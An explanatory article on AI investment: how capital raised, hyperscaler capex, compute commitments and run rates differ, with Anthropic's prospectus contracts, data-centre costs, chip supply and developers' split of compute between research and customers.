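# How investment in large language models affects the pace of AI progress and safety work

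## Where the money comes from and how it is counted

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its predictions depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. When these are set well, the program can produce essays, working software and commands that operate other programs. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. These two companies and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Companies and investors now put hundreds of billions of dollars a year into building and running language models. People disagree about whether that money makes the models improve faster, and about how it affects the research and testing meant to keep them under control. Much of the disagreement starts because people use spending figures that measure different things.

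Training sets a model's parameters. The developer feeds text through the model, measures how far off each prediction was, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. Both consist of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in training, and about two in inference. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, that would take one chip about 3,800 years, or 50,000 chips four weeks. A 1,000-token answer from the same model would occupy one chip for two seconds, but a billion such answers a day would keep about 23,000 chips busy around the clock. A model that works on a piece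 of software for hours processes far more than 1,000 tokens.

The industry calls this computing power compute. Developers rent much of theirs from hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centres. In *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, Saxena (2026) includes Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the hyperscalers. Saxena writes that one of their sites can draw from 300 megawatts to more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

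### Five sums that reports mix up

Capital raised is the money that investors hand to a company, usually for shares. The largest recent case is Anthropic's initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the general public. On November 18, 2026, the company priced its shares at $83. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, reported $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private placement, a sale of shares to a few chosen buyers. That total was out of date within two days, because the banks that ran the sale used an option to buy 147 million more shares. Nairametrics, in *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026), put the final offering at $93.5 billion, or $119.5 billion with the placement. ABC Color, in *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares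 su salida a bolsa* (2026), took the same totals from the company's statement. About $1.9 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling, so Anthropic received roughly $117.6 billion before fees.

OpenAI still raises its capital privately. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion of a round that may reach $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* in Hindustan Times. Its backers include asset managers, venture capital firms, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and a syndicate from the United Arab Emirates. In March the company raised $122 billion.

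Adding up announcements of this kind gives too high a total, because companies announce some of the money twice. Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 included $15 billion that hyperscalers had already pledged, as PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic Becomes World's Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion*. Google put $10 billion into the November placement, but Observer reports in *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) that this payment reduced what Google still owed under an earlier agreement.

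Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lasting assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power supply. Hyperscalers report it in their accounts, and it is by far the largest of the yearly flows. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for four companies in the third quarter of 2026: $75.8 billion at Amazon, more than $50 billion at Alphabet, $45.2 billion at Microsoft and $35 billion at Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives more than $210 billion for the same four, in part because it includes Amazon's finance leases, which work much like purchases on credit. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds Oracle and reports $230.4 billion, which is $31.8 billion more than the five companies' operations brought in.

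PYMNTS and the Financial Times must define the spending differently, because for the same quarter of 2025 PYMNTS reports $105.8 billion for five companies while the Financial Times reports $113 billion for four. Subtracting the first total from the last therefore does not give Oracle's spending. The growth rate also depends on the definition, at 83% on one count and 118% on the other. Fitzgerald adds up the four companies' own guidance for 2026 and gets between $720 billion and $740 billion. Not all of this goes to language models. Of the $78.7 billion that he attributes to Amazon in the third quarter, $51.1 billion belongs to its cloud division, which has many customers who want ordinary storage and databases.

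A compute commitment is a promise to buy or lease capacity in the future, and how binding it is depends on the contract. Commitments are the largest figures in the news and the furthest from actual spending. The Tech Portal, citing the amended filing of November 2, puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, almost entirely for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Only $69.8 billion, about 8%, falls due within twelve months. AIStockWire, a small tracker of signed contracts, lists $671.5 billion for Anthropic in mid-November and $730.4 billion for OpenAI, both at face value and including optional capacity (*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI*, 2026). Another OpenAI figure, $856 billion, comes from a presentation in which the company projected its future compute spending for investors, so it is not a total of signed contracts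 (Stan, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, 2026).

The hyperscalers have also committed money to builders, power companies and chip makers. Capital's article *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari* reports Bloomberg's count of $3.2 trillion in commitments by the same four companies and Oracle, including $1.3 trillion for leases that have not yet begun. The total is a poor measure of spending on AI because some of those leases run for thirty years, and it also includes film and music licences at Amazon and Alphabet and consumer gadgets at Meta.

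A developer's annual spending is a smaller and more solid number. In 2025 Anthropic took in about $4.6 billion and made an operating loss of $8 billion, which implies costs of about $12.6 billion; it spent $7.33 billion of that on compute, as Observer reported in *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). The company now spends more in a quarter than it did in all of 2025. The Tech Portal reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, which implies costs of about $17.5 billion. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same three months, which implies costs of about $21 billion. OpenAI's loss is an "adjusted" figure, which usually excludes some expenses, so the full cost is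 probably higher. Net losses are a worse guide to spending. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.29 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on its convertible notes and involved no payment.

The last of the five is the revenue run rate, which is a company's sales over a short recent period scaled up to a year. Financial Express explains in *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) that this is not the same as reported annual revenue. Khaleej Times reports in *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) that Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on October 31. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the company is growing very fast.

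OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September (Gulf News, *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*), but for some weeks the press had reported $70 billion. *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (Business Today, 2026) explains that the higher figure came from investors, who had calculated a base of $40 billion using Anthropic's method and then added the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about. OpenAI calculates run rate differently, so ranking the two companies by it is unreliable.

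### One dollar in four places

Adding these sums together would be misleading, because some cover three months and others a decade, and because the same dollar can be counted more than once. For example, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, might pay one dollar for a new Anthropic share. Anthropic might then promise that dollar to a cloud company in return for computing time, and the cloud company might buy Nvidia chips to supply it.

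| What happens | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the share | $1 of capital raised by Anthropic |
| Anthropic signs for computing time | $1 of compute commitments |
| The cloud company buys the chips | $1 of hyperscaler capex |
| Anthropic uses the chips and pays | $1 of developer spending |

The right-hand column adds up to four dollars, but only one dollar left Nvidia, and it came back as revenue. In practice Nvidia would get back less, because the cloud company would spend part of the dollar on buildings and electricity and keep part as profit. If a subscriber's payment covers the bill instead, that dollar also counts towards the run rate.

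Anthropic's private placement is a case of suppliers investing in their own customer. Observer lists the seven buyers: Google and Nvidia with $10 billion each, the chip maker AMD with $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and the memory maker Micron with $1 billion each, and an arm of TSMC, which manufactures chips for other firms, with $500 million. All of them sell cloud services or chips, and stand to gain if Anthropic buys more of either. Money can also flow back to an investor, because Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $84.5 billion for Nvidia-powered capacity associated with SpaceX, though it can largely cancel the agreement at 90 days' notice. In a similar, earlier deal in November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Business Standard's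 *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

Nobody can trace an individual dollar around such a circle, since all the money goes into one bank account, so it is more useful to look at the share of funding that comes from suppliers. Suppliers provided $26 billion of the $119.5 billion in Anthropic's share sale, or 22%, and the rest came from outside the circle. The share was far larger in OpenAI's February 2026 fundraising, where Amazon provided $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion of the $110 billion total, or 73% together (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026).

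The source of the money may not matter much for the pace of progress, because a chip does the same computation whether Nvidia or a pension fund paid for it. The source matters more when chip orders are used as a sign of demand. A supplier that invests in its customer is in effect paying part of the customer's bill, so the customer's order is weaker evidence that people want its product than an order paid for out of sales.

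### Does the money drive the progress?

According to the argument that capital drives progress, money buys compute and researchers' time, which produce more capable models, and the same models would have arrived later with less money. OpenAI made its own version of this argument when it closed a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, saying it would use the capital to "push the frontiers of AI research even further" and to expand its compute. NBC Los Angeles reported in *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record* (2025) that about $18 billion was to go to Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank and Oracle. OpenAI had an incentive to say this because it was raising money, so its statement is evidence only of what it meant to buy, not of what the purchase achieved.

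A rival explanation is that most progress comes from better training methods and better data, which let a developer reach a given capability with less compute. If so, a company with half the money and the same researchers would have got nearly as far. But researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The other rival explanation is that capital follows progress, because models improve and customers pay for them. Events in 2026 offer plenty of support for this. *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (O'Brien, 2026) connects the May round with a surge in demand for Claude. Gulf News attributes OpenAI's third-quarter recovery partly to competitive new models, price cuts and a sharper focus on AI agents. If this were the only explanation, spending and capability would still rise together, even though spending had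 contributed nothing to capability. A chart showing both rising, however steeply, therefore cannot settle which explanation is right.

Capital can drive progress while progress attracts capital, with each round of funding paying for the models that attract the next. To tell how much the money contributes, one would want a case in which funding changed for reasons largely unrelated to model quality. The autumn of 2026 offers an imperfect one. OpenAI had planned to raise $30 billion or more, but Hindustan Times reports that it scaled the plan back during a fall in AI shares. If capital drives progress, such a shortfall should slow improvement in the company's models after some delay; if ideas drive it, the shortfall should make little difference. But a shortfall of about $10 billion is small compared with the $122 billion raised in March, so its effect would be hard to detect.

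## Long-term contracts for computing capacity

A funding shortfall takes time to affect a developer's models, because developers order compute long before they use it. Anthropic's results for mid-2026 reflect capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Developers usually place these orders before they have earned the money to pay for them. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and ended the year with minimum purchase commitments of about $55 billion, not counting equipment leases. Six months later, those commitments had grown to $265.6 billion.

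Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, gives the best view of these contracts. Anthropic published it on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the second amendment raised the company's total commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 30, 2027. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and payments continue until 2045.

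### From order to payment

AI developers often order computing capacity before it exists. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Anthropic expected the first chips to come online in 2027.

A supplier that builds capacity for one customer usually protects itself with a take-or-pay clause, under which the customer owes an agreed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. If it bought only $80 billion of Amazon's services in that time, it would still owe the other $30 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's description of its similar contract with Google: "If our actual spend falls short,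 we must pay Google the difference."

With an equipment lease, the developer rents the chips themselves. Anthropic has five-year leases on TPU equipment through Broadcom, with rent of about $161.2 billion before interest. To house the chips, it rents space from companies that supply the land, power and staff, under a programme called Anthropic Direct. This gives Anthropic more choice of suppliers, but if a building is finished late, the company could be paying rent on chips it cannot yet use.

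Somebody has to buy the equipment before Anthropic pays rent on it, usually with borrowed money. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* relays Fortune's account of a $63 billion deal from October 2026. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone finance a new company, which buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's exposure could reach about $43 billion.

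Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward its quarterly lease payments. Anthropic can borrow the money by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that Broadcom can exchange for Anthropic shares. The interest rate is 9%, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may then convert the notes at 85% of the market price. The loan therefore becomes more expensive when Anthropic has less money to repay it.

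Only about 8% of the total is due in the first year because most payments begin when the capacity arrives. If half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, Anthropic will owe about $380 billion in the 39 months after September 2027, or roughly $117 billion a year. These contracts alone would then cost three times as much per year as Anthropic's compute did in the third quarter of 2026, when it spent about $9.8 billion, a rate of $39 billion a year.

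### Which promises are binding

The table compares the partners in the confidential draft Reuters saw in September with those in the public prospectus of October 26. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the exit terms are those Tom's Hardware found in the public version.

| Partner | Draft | October 26 | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases) | 161.2 | 161.2 | Only after a default |
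| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| AMD | over 20 | over 20 | Only after a serious breach, but the contract fixes no sum |
| Nscale | not counted | up to 44.6 | After a serious breach or missed delivery targets |
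| Lambda | not counted | 41.3 | Mostly if Lambda cannot secure a site in time |
| Google and others, TPUs for 2028–31 | not counted | 125–150 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |
| Sum | 518 | 782–807 | |

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are the clearest example of a large deal whose total value could shrink. In May 2026 NDTV Profit's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* reported payments of $1.25 billion a month. Hindustan Times, citing the prospectus, reports that by October the two companies had expanded the arrangement to a maximum of $120.5 billion, and that Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic expects that to happen in December.

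But either company can end these contracts. The periods in which neither may cancel expire in January and March 2027, and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts could then end as early as late April and late June. Even at the full rate, Anthropic would pay about $22 billion from December through June, less than a fifth of the maximum. An unconfirmed account of an analyst meeting, circulated on X in November, said Anthropic would leave by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Nobody has reported a cancellation notice.

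Press releases are weaker evidence of future spending than any of these contracts. Anthropic's April announcement gave no price and no exit terms. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic that press reports valued at $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found no trace of it in CoreWeave's filings with the US securities regulator. The deal may still be real, but without that disclosure an outsider cannot tell how much of the money CoreWeave could demand if Anthropic backed out.

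### Why the totals disagree

Reuters's figure of $518 billion is the sum of the six amounts in the draft. Anthropic said in the draft that about 80% of this total could not be cancelled or was payable regardless of use. The amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $413.7 billion, which is 80% of the total, so the flexible commitments appear to be those with SpaceXAI and AMD.

The figure of $807 billion is MarketWatch's estimate of potential spending. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that it mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen. The New York Times reached the same maximum, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and so did Tom's Hardware. The $289 billion between this figure and Reuters's has three sources:

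- up to $150 billion is for TPUs that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031, at an estimated price;
- $86 billion is for Nscale and Lambda, two specialised cloud companies that the draft total left out;
- $53 billion comes from larger amounts for SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Google.

Michael Burry, an investor who has criticised the financing of AI, puts the total at $537 billion in a post described in Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Flags Complex Circular Financing Webs*. He leaves out SpaceXAI and the reserved TPUs, so his figure is closer to what Anthropic must pay.

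Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, describe the $417 billion as future compute and infrastructure leases. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, again relaying Fortune, describes it as agreements in place at the end of 2025 that start in 2026 or 2027 and last from one to twenty years. If that date is right, nearly all of the $417 billion must have been leases, since Anthropic's other purchase commitments were only about $55 billion at the time. Adding the reserved TPUs gives Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion.

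Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in a week later. That total, $900.9 billion, is more than MarketWatch's figure plus a few new deals. Mint reports that it excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without a fixed price. These look like the reserved TPUs and the AMD order, which MarketWatch's figure seems to include. Without those two, the October column comes to $637 billion, so at least $264 billion of Anthropic's total must come from other contracts or later additions. Long data-centre leases are a likely source, because the payments run to 2045 and no contract in the table with a stated end date runs beyond 2036. For example, Cape Fear Advisors found a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky from TeraWulf, a data-centre developer.

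### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI has postponed its share sale to next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, so outsiders cannot yet check its contracts in a prospectus. By November 2025 the company had announced more than $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025). Much of that was for Stargate, which was expected to cost $500 billion. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX were to share the cost.

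OpenAI later put its compute spending to 2030 at $600 billion, and its investor presentation of July 2026 projected $856 billion. Both figures are plans for OpenAI's own spending, whereas the earlier figure counts announced deals, some of them with partners who were to pay a share. The differences between the figures therefore don't show that OpenAI cancelled $400 billion of contracts and then signed $256 billion of new ones. The $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts that AIStockWire lists is a better guide to what the company might owe, though it includes optional capacity. If that list is complete, at least $126 billion of the July plan was not under contract, and OpenAI could drop that part without paying anyone.

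### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are much firmer than its customers' commitments to buy from it. Usage-based sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many Anthropic customers can use less, or leave, with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue and minimum purchase commitments about 25 times as large.

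This arrangement is very profitable while demand grows faster than capacity. Compute costs fell from 251% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026. According to Hindustan Times, revenue in that second quarter was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while compute costs were 300% higher. In the third quarter the share rose to 58%. If sales fell, losses would grow just as quickly. A 10% drop from third-quarter revenue would remove about $1.7 billion, and if no costs fell with it, the quarterly operating loss would grow from $567 million to about $2.3 billion. In practice Anthropic would save some reseller fees, but it would still owe the minimum for compute, as it would if it stopped selling or training a model for safety reasons.

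Anthropic's ability to pay these bills depends mostly on its growth. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) reports that the company has forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. A compute bill of $117 billion would be about 60% of that, close to the share it spends on compute now. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, the same bill would exceed revenue by about 70%. To reach the forecast from October's run rate of $81 billion, Anthropic has to grow by about 4.5% a month. Burry puts its growth in August and September at 3% to 7% a month, so the forecast is plausible but far from certain.

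A crisis in the next year looks unlikely. On September 30 Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit, and the November share sale added more than $100 billion. Together these would cover the first year's commitments more than three times over. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) similarly concludes that the company's finances are in good shape, but that its annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend. Anthropic is also trying to pass some of the risk on to customers by offering them cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums.

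### When a supplier cannot pay for delivery

The supplier may also fail. A smaller cloud company has to raise money for chips and a building before it can bill its customer, and lenders may refuse if they doubt either the supplier or the customer. Anthropic has some protection because it pays Nscale only for capacity that Nscale has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, and because either side can end $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda does not secure its site in time. Anthropic's commitments could therefore shrink by tens of billions of dollars even if its own plans do not change.

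If a supplier failed to deliver, the developer would keep its money but lose the compute. Anthropic says demand already exceeds its capacity, so it would lose sales if a data centre were late. It could buy short-term capacity elsewhere at a higher price, or take chips away from research to serve customers. Either would slow its work on new models. Amazon and Google are much less likely to fail as suppliers, because they can borrow against their own large businesses.

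Supplier guarantees make such failures rarer, but they concentrate more of the risk on the supplier. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could face claims on its guarantee and losses on its notes while also losing a major customer. The equipment might also sell badly. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are harder to lease to others than Nvidia's chips because fewer companies can use them. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School warned that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

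Governments might bail out developers, but developers cannot count on it. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could help finance chips, but the company soon backtracked. David Sacks, then the White House's top AI official, replied that there would be no federal bailout, and that if one leading company failed, others would take its place. But those companies borrow from many of the same lenders, so a large default could delay their data centres too.

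## From dollars to chips and research

A data centre with one gigawatt of power for its servers costs about $44 billion to build. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI inputs such as computing power, attributes $30 billion of that to computing hardware and $14 billion to the rest, including land, buildings and electrical equipment. Newer chips raise the price. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that would pay for 3,557 racks of servers at $9.1 million each.

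*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* includes a breakdown by the research firm Bernstein, in which mechanical and electrical systems make up nearly a third of the cost. Electrical transformers account for only about 5%, but the chips cannot run without them, so a late delivery can leave billions of dollars of hardware idle.

For a developer that rents its compute, the yearly cost is more useful than the construction cost. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year. Each $1 billion of servers adds about $240 million to the annual cost, including the return that investors require, while $1 billion of buildings adds about $130 million because buildings last longer. The total depends heavily on how long the hardware lasts. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if the hardware lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.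 Electricity matters much less, at about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total, for the average price and usage in Epoch's model. Foxconn expects an electricity bill of $1.3 billion, but it estimates that the hardware loses about six times that much in value each year.

Companies that rent compute also pay for the cloud company's profit and risk. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If its capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts over the year, OpenAI paid about $13 billion per gigawatt, 50% more than the modelled cost of owning the site.

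A data center that can draw one gigawatt takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track large American sites from the first visible land clearing until they reach that capacity. The estimate leaves out the time a company needs to find land and arrange a power supply, so the full wait is longer. The first buildings can open earlier, but money committed to a new site in late 2026 would buy little computing before 2028.

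### When prices absorb the money

When chip prices rise, computing power grows more slowly than spending. If a company raises its chip budget by 50% while prices rise by 30%, it gets only 15% more chips. Suppliers of memory, chips and power cannot expand quickly, so when many buyers compete for limited supply, much of the extra money goes into higher prices. Meta gave component prices as the main reason for raising its 2026 capital spending forecast, and that part of the increase did not add computing power.

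Developers have had the same problem with rented compute. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5 billion of capacity at short notice, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. OpenAI also bought expensive compute at short notice in 2025, when demand exceeded its expectations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

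Over several years, however, computing power has grown faster than spending. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while hyperscalers' capital spending had been growing by about 70% a year as of May 2026. Better chips explain most of the difference. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation. Combined with 70% more spending, that gives about 2.5 times the computing power. But performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

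The amount of computing power each dollar buys may be growing more slowly than before. In the third quarter of 2026, hyperscaler capex was 83% or 118% higher than a year earlier, depending on the count. If the computing power of new chips still grew 2.5 times, each dollar of capex bought between 15% and 37% more computing power than a year before, below the 49% trend. Higher prices could explain the gap, but so could companies paying for land and buildings before buying chips. The 2.5 is an average since 2024, so growth in 2026 alone may have been faster or slower. The shortage may already be easing, since around the start of December a headline in The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

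A single developer can get more compute by outbidding others, but the industry as a whole can get more only when suppliers produce more. More funding for OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore speed up that company's work immediately, partly by taking chips from other users, while total supply increases later.

### Who uses the chips

Frontier developers can still take chips from many other users. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. By the end of 2025, suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which 12 to 16 million were probably running. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the running capacity and that the five frontier developers with the most capacity together probably used less than half.

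Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) later gave an estimate for each company at the end of 2025. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
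| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38%. If only 12 million were running, their share would be 51%, so frontier developers probably use less than half, though this isn't certain. The rest probably ran smaller companies' language models, systems for images, biology and robotics, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Even the companies that own frontier labs use many of their chips for other things. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes outside customers as well as businesses using its Gemini models. Outside analysts thought that in mid-2025 Meta divided its compute about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems.

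Hyperscaler capex is therefore a poor measure of investment in frontier models, and the leading developers can grow faster than the chip supply for a while. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute, and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling each year would then require capex to more than double annually, even with better chips. With capex starting at about $1 trillion a year, that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

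### Research, training and customers

A developer must choose between using its compute to serve customers now and using it to work on better models. Compute is its largest cost. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

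Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not publish a breakdown of how it is used, but Tom's Hardware estimated one from the company's prospectus. Of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. Internal use includes running Claude for Anthropic's staff, so not all of this money went directly into developing models.

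According to leaked documents that Jacobs describes in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI's 2025 costs included $19.18 billion for research and development (R&D), $7.5 billion for delivering its products and $5.73 billion for sales and marketing. The R&D figure covers more than compute, and $10.59 billion of it went to Microsoft, then one of OpenAI's main cloud suppliers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference.

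The table compares these estimates with older ones, in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures for OpenAI split the reported $16 billion bill roughly in half.

| Developer and period | Total compute | Serving users | R&D and internal use | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 16 | about 8 | about 8 | about 50% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 2.33 | up to 1.14 | at least 1.20 | at least 51% |
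| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 8.95 | up to 3.02 | at least 5.93 | at least 66% |

OpenAI moved towards serving users while Anthropic moved towards research. One reason is that Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold between the two half-years while its cost of serving customers only slightly more than doubled, which left far more money for research. Anthropic also had more demand than it could serve, so it would have spent more on serving customers if it had not kept so much compute for other work.

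The 2024 figures for OpenAI are out of date, but unlike the newer ones, they show how much of the research money went into finished models. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, a tenth of its spending on R&D compute. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The estimate relies on investor documents from September 2024 and on guesses about GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model. Epoch assumed that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip. Those ranges give a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, and even the highest figure is less than a quarter of the total for R&D compute.

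Smaller companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated from the share-sale documents of two Chinese developers that final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Final runs would make up a larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

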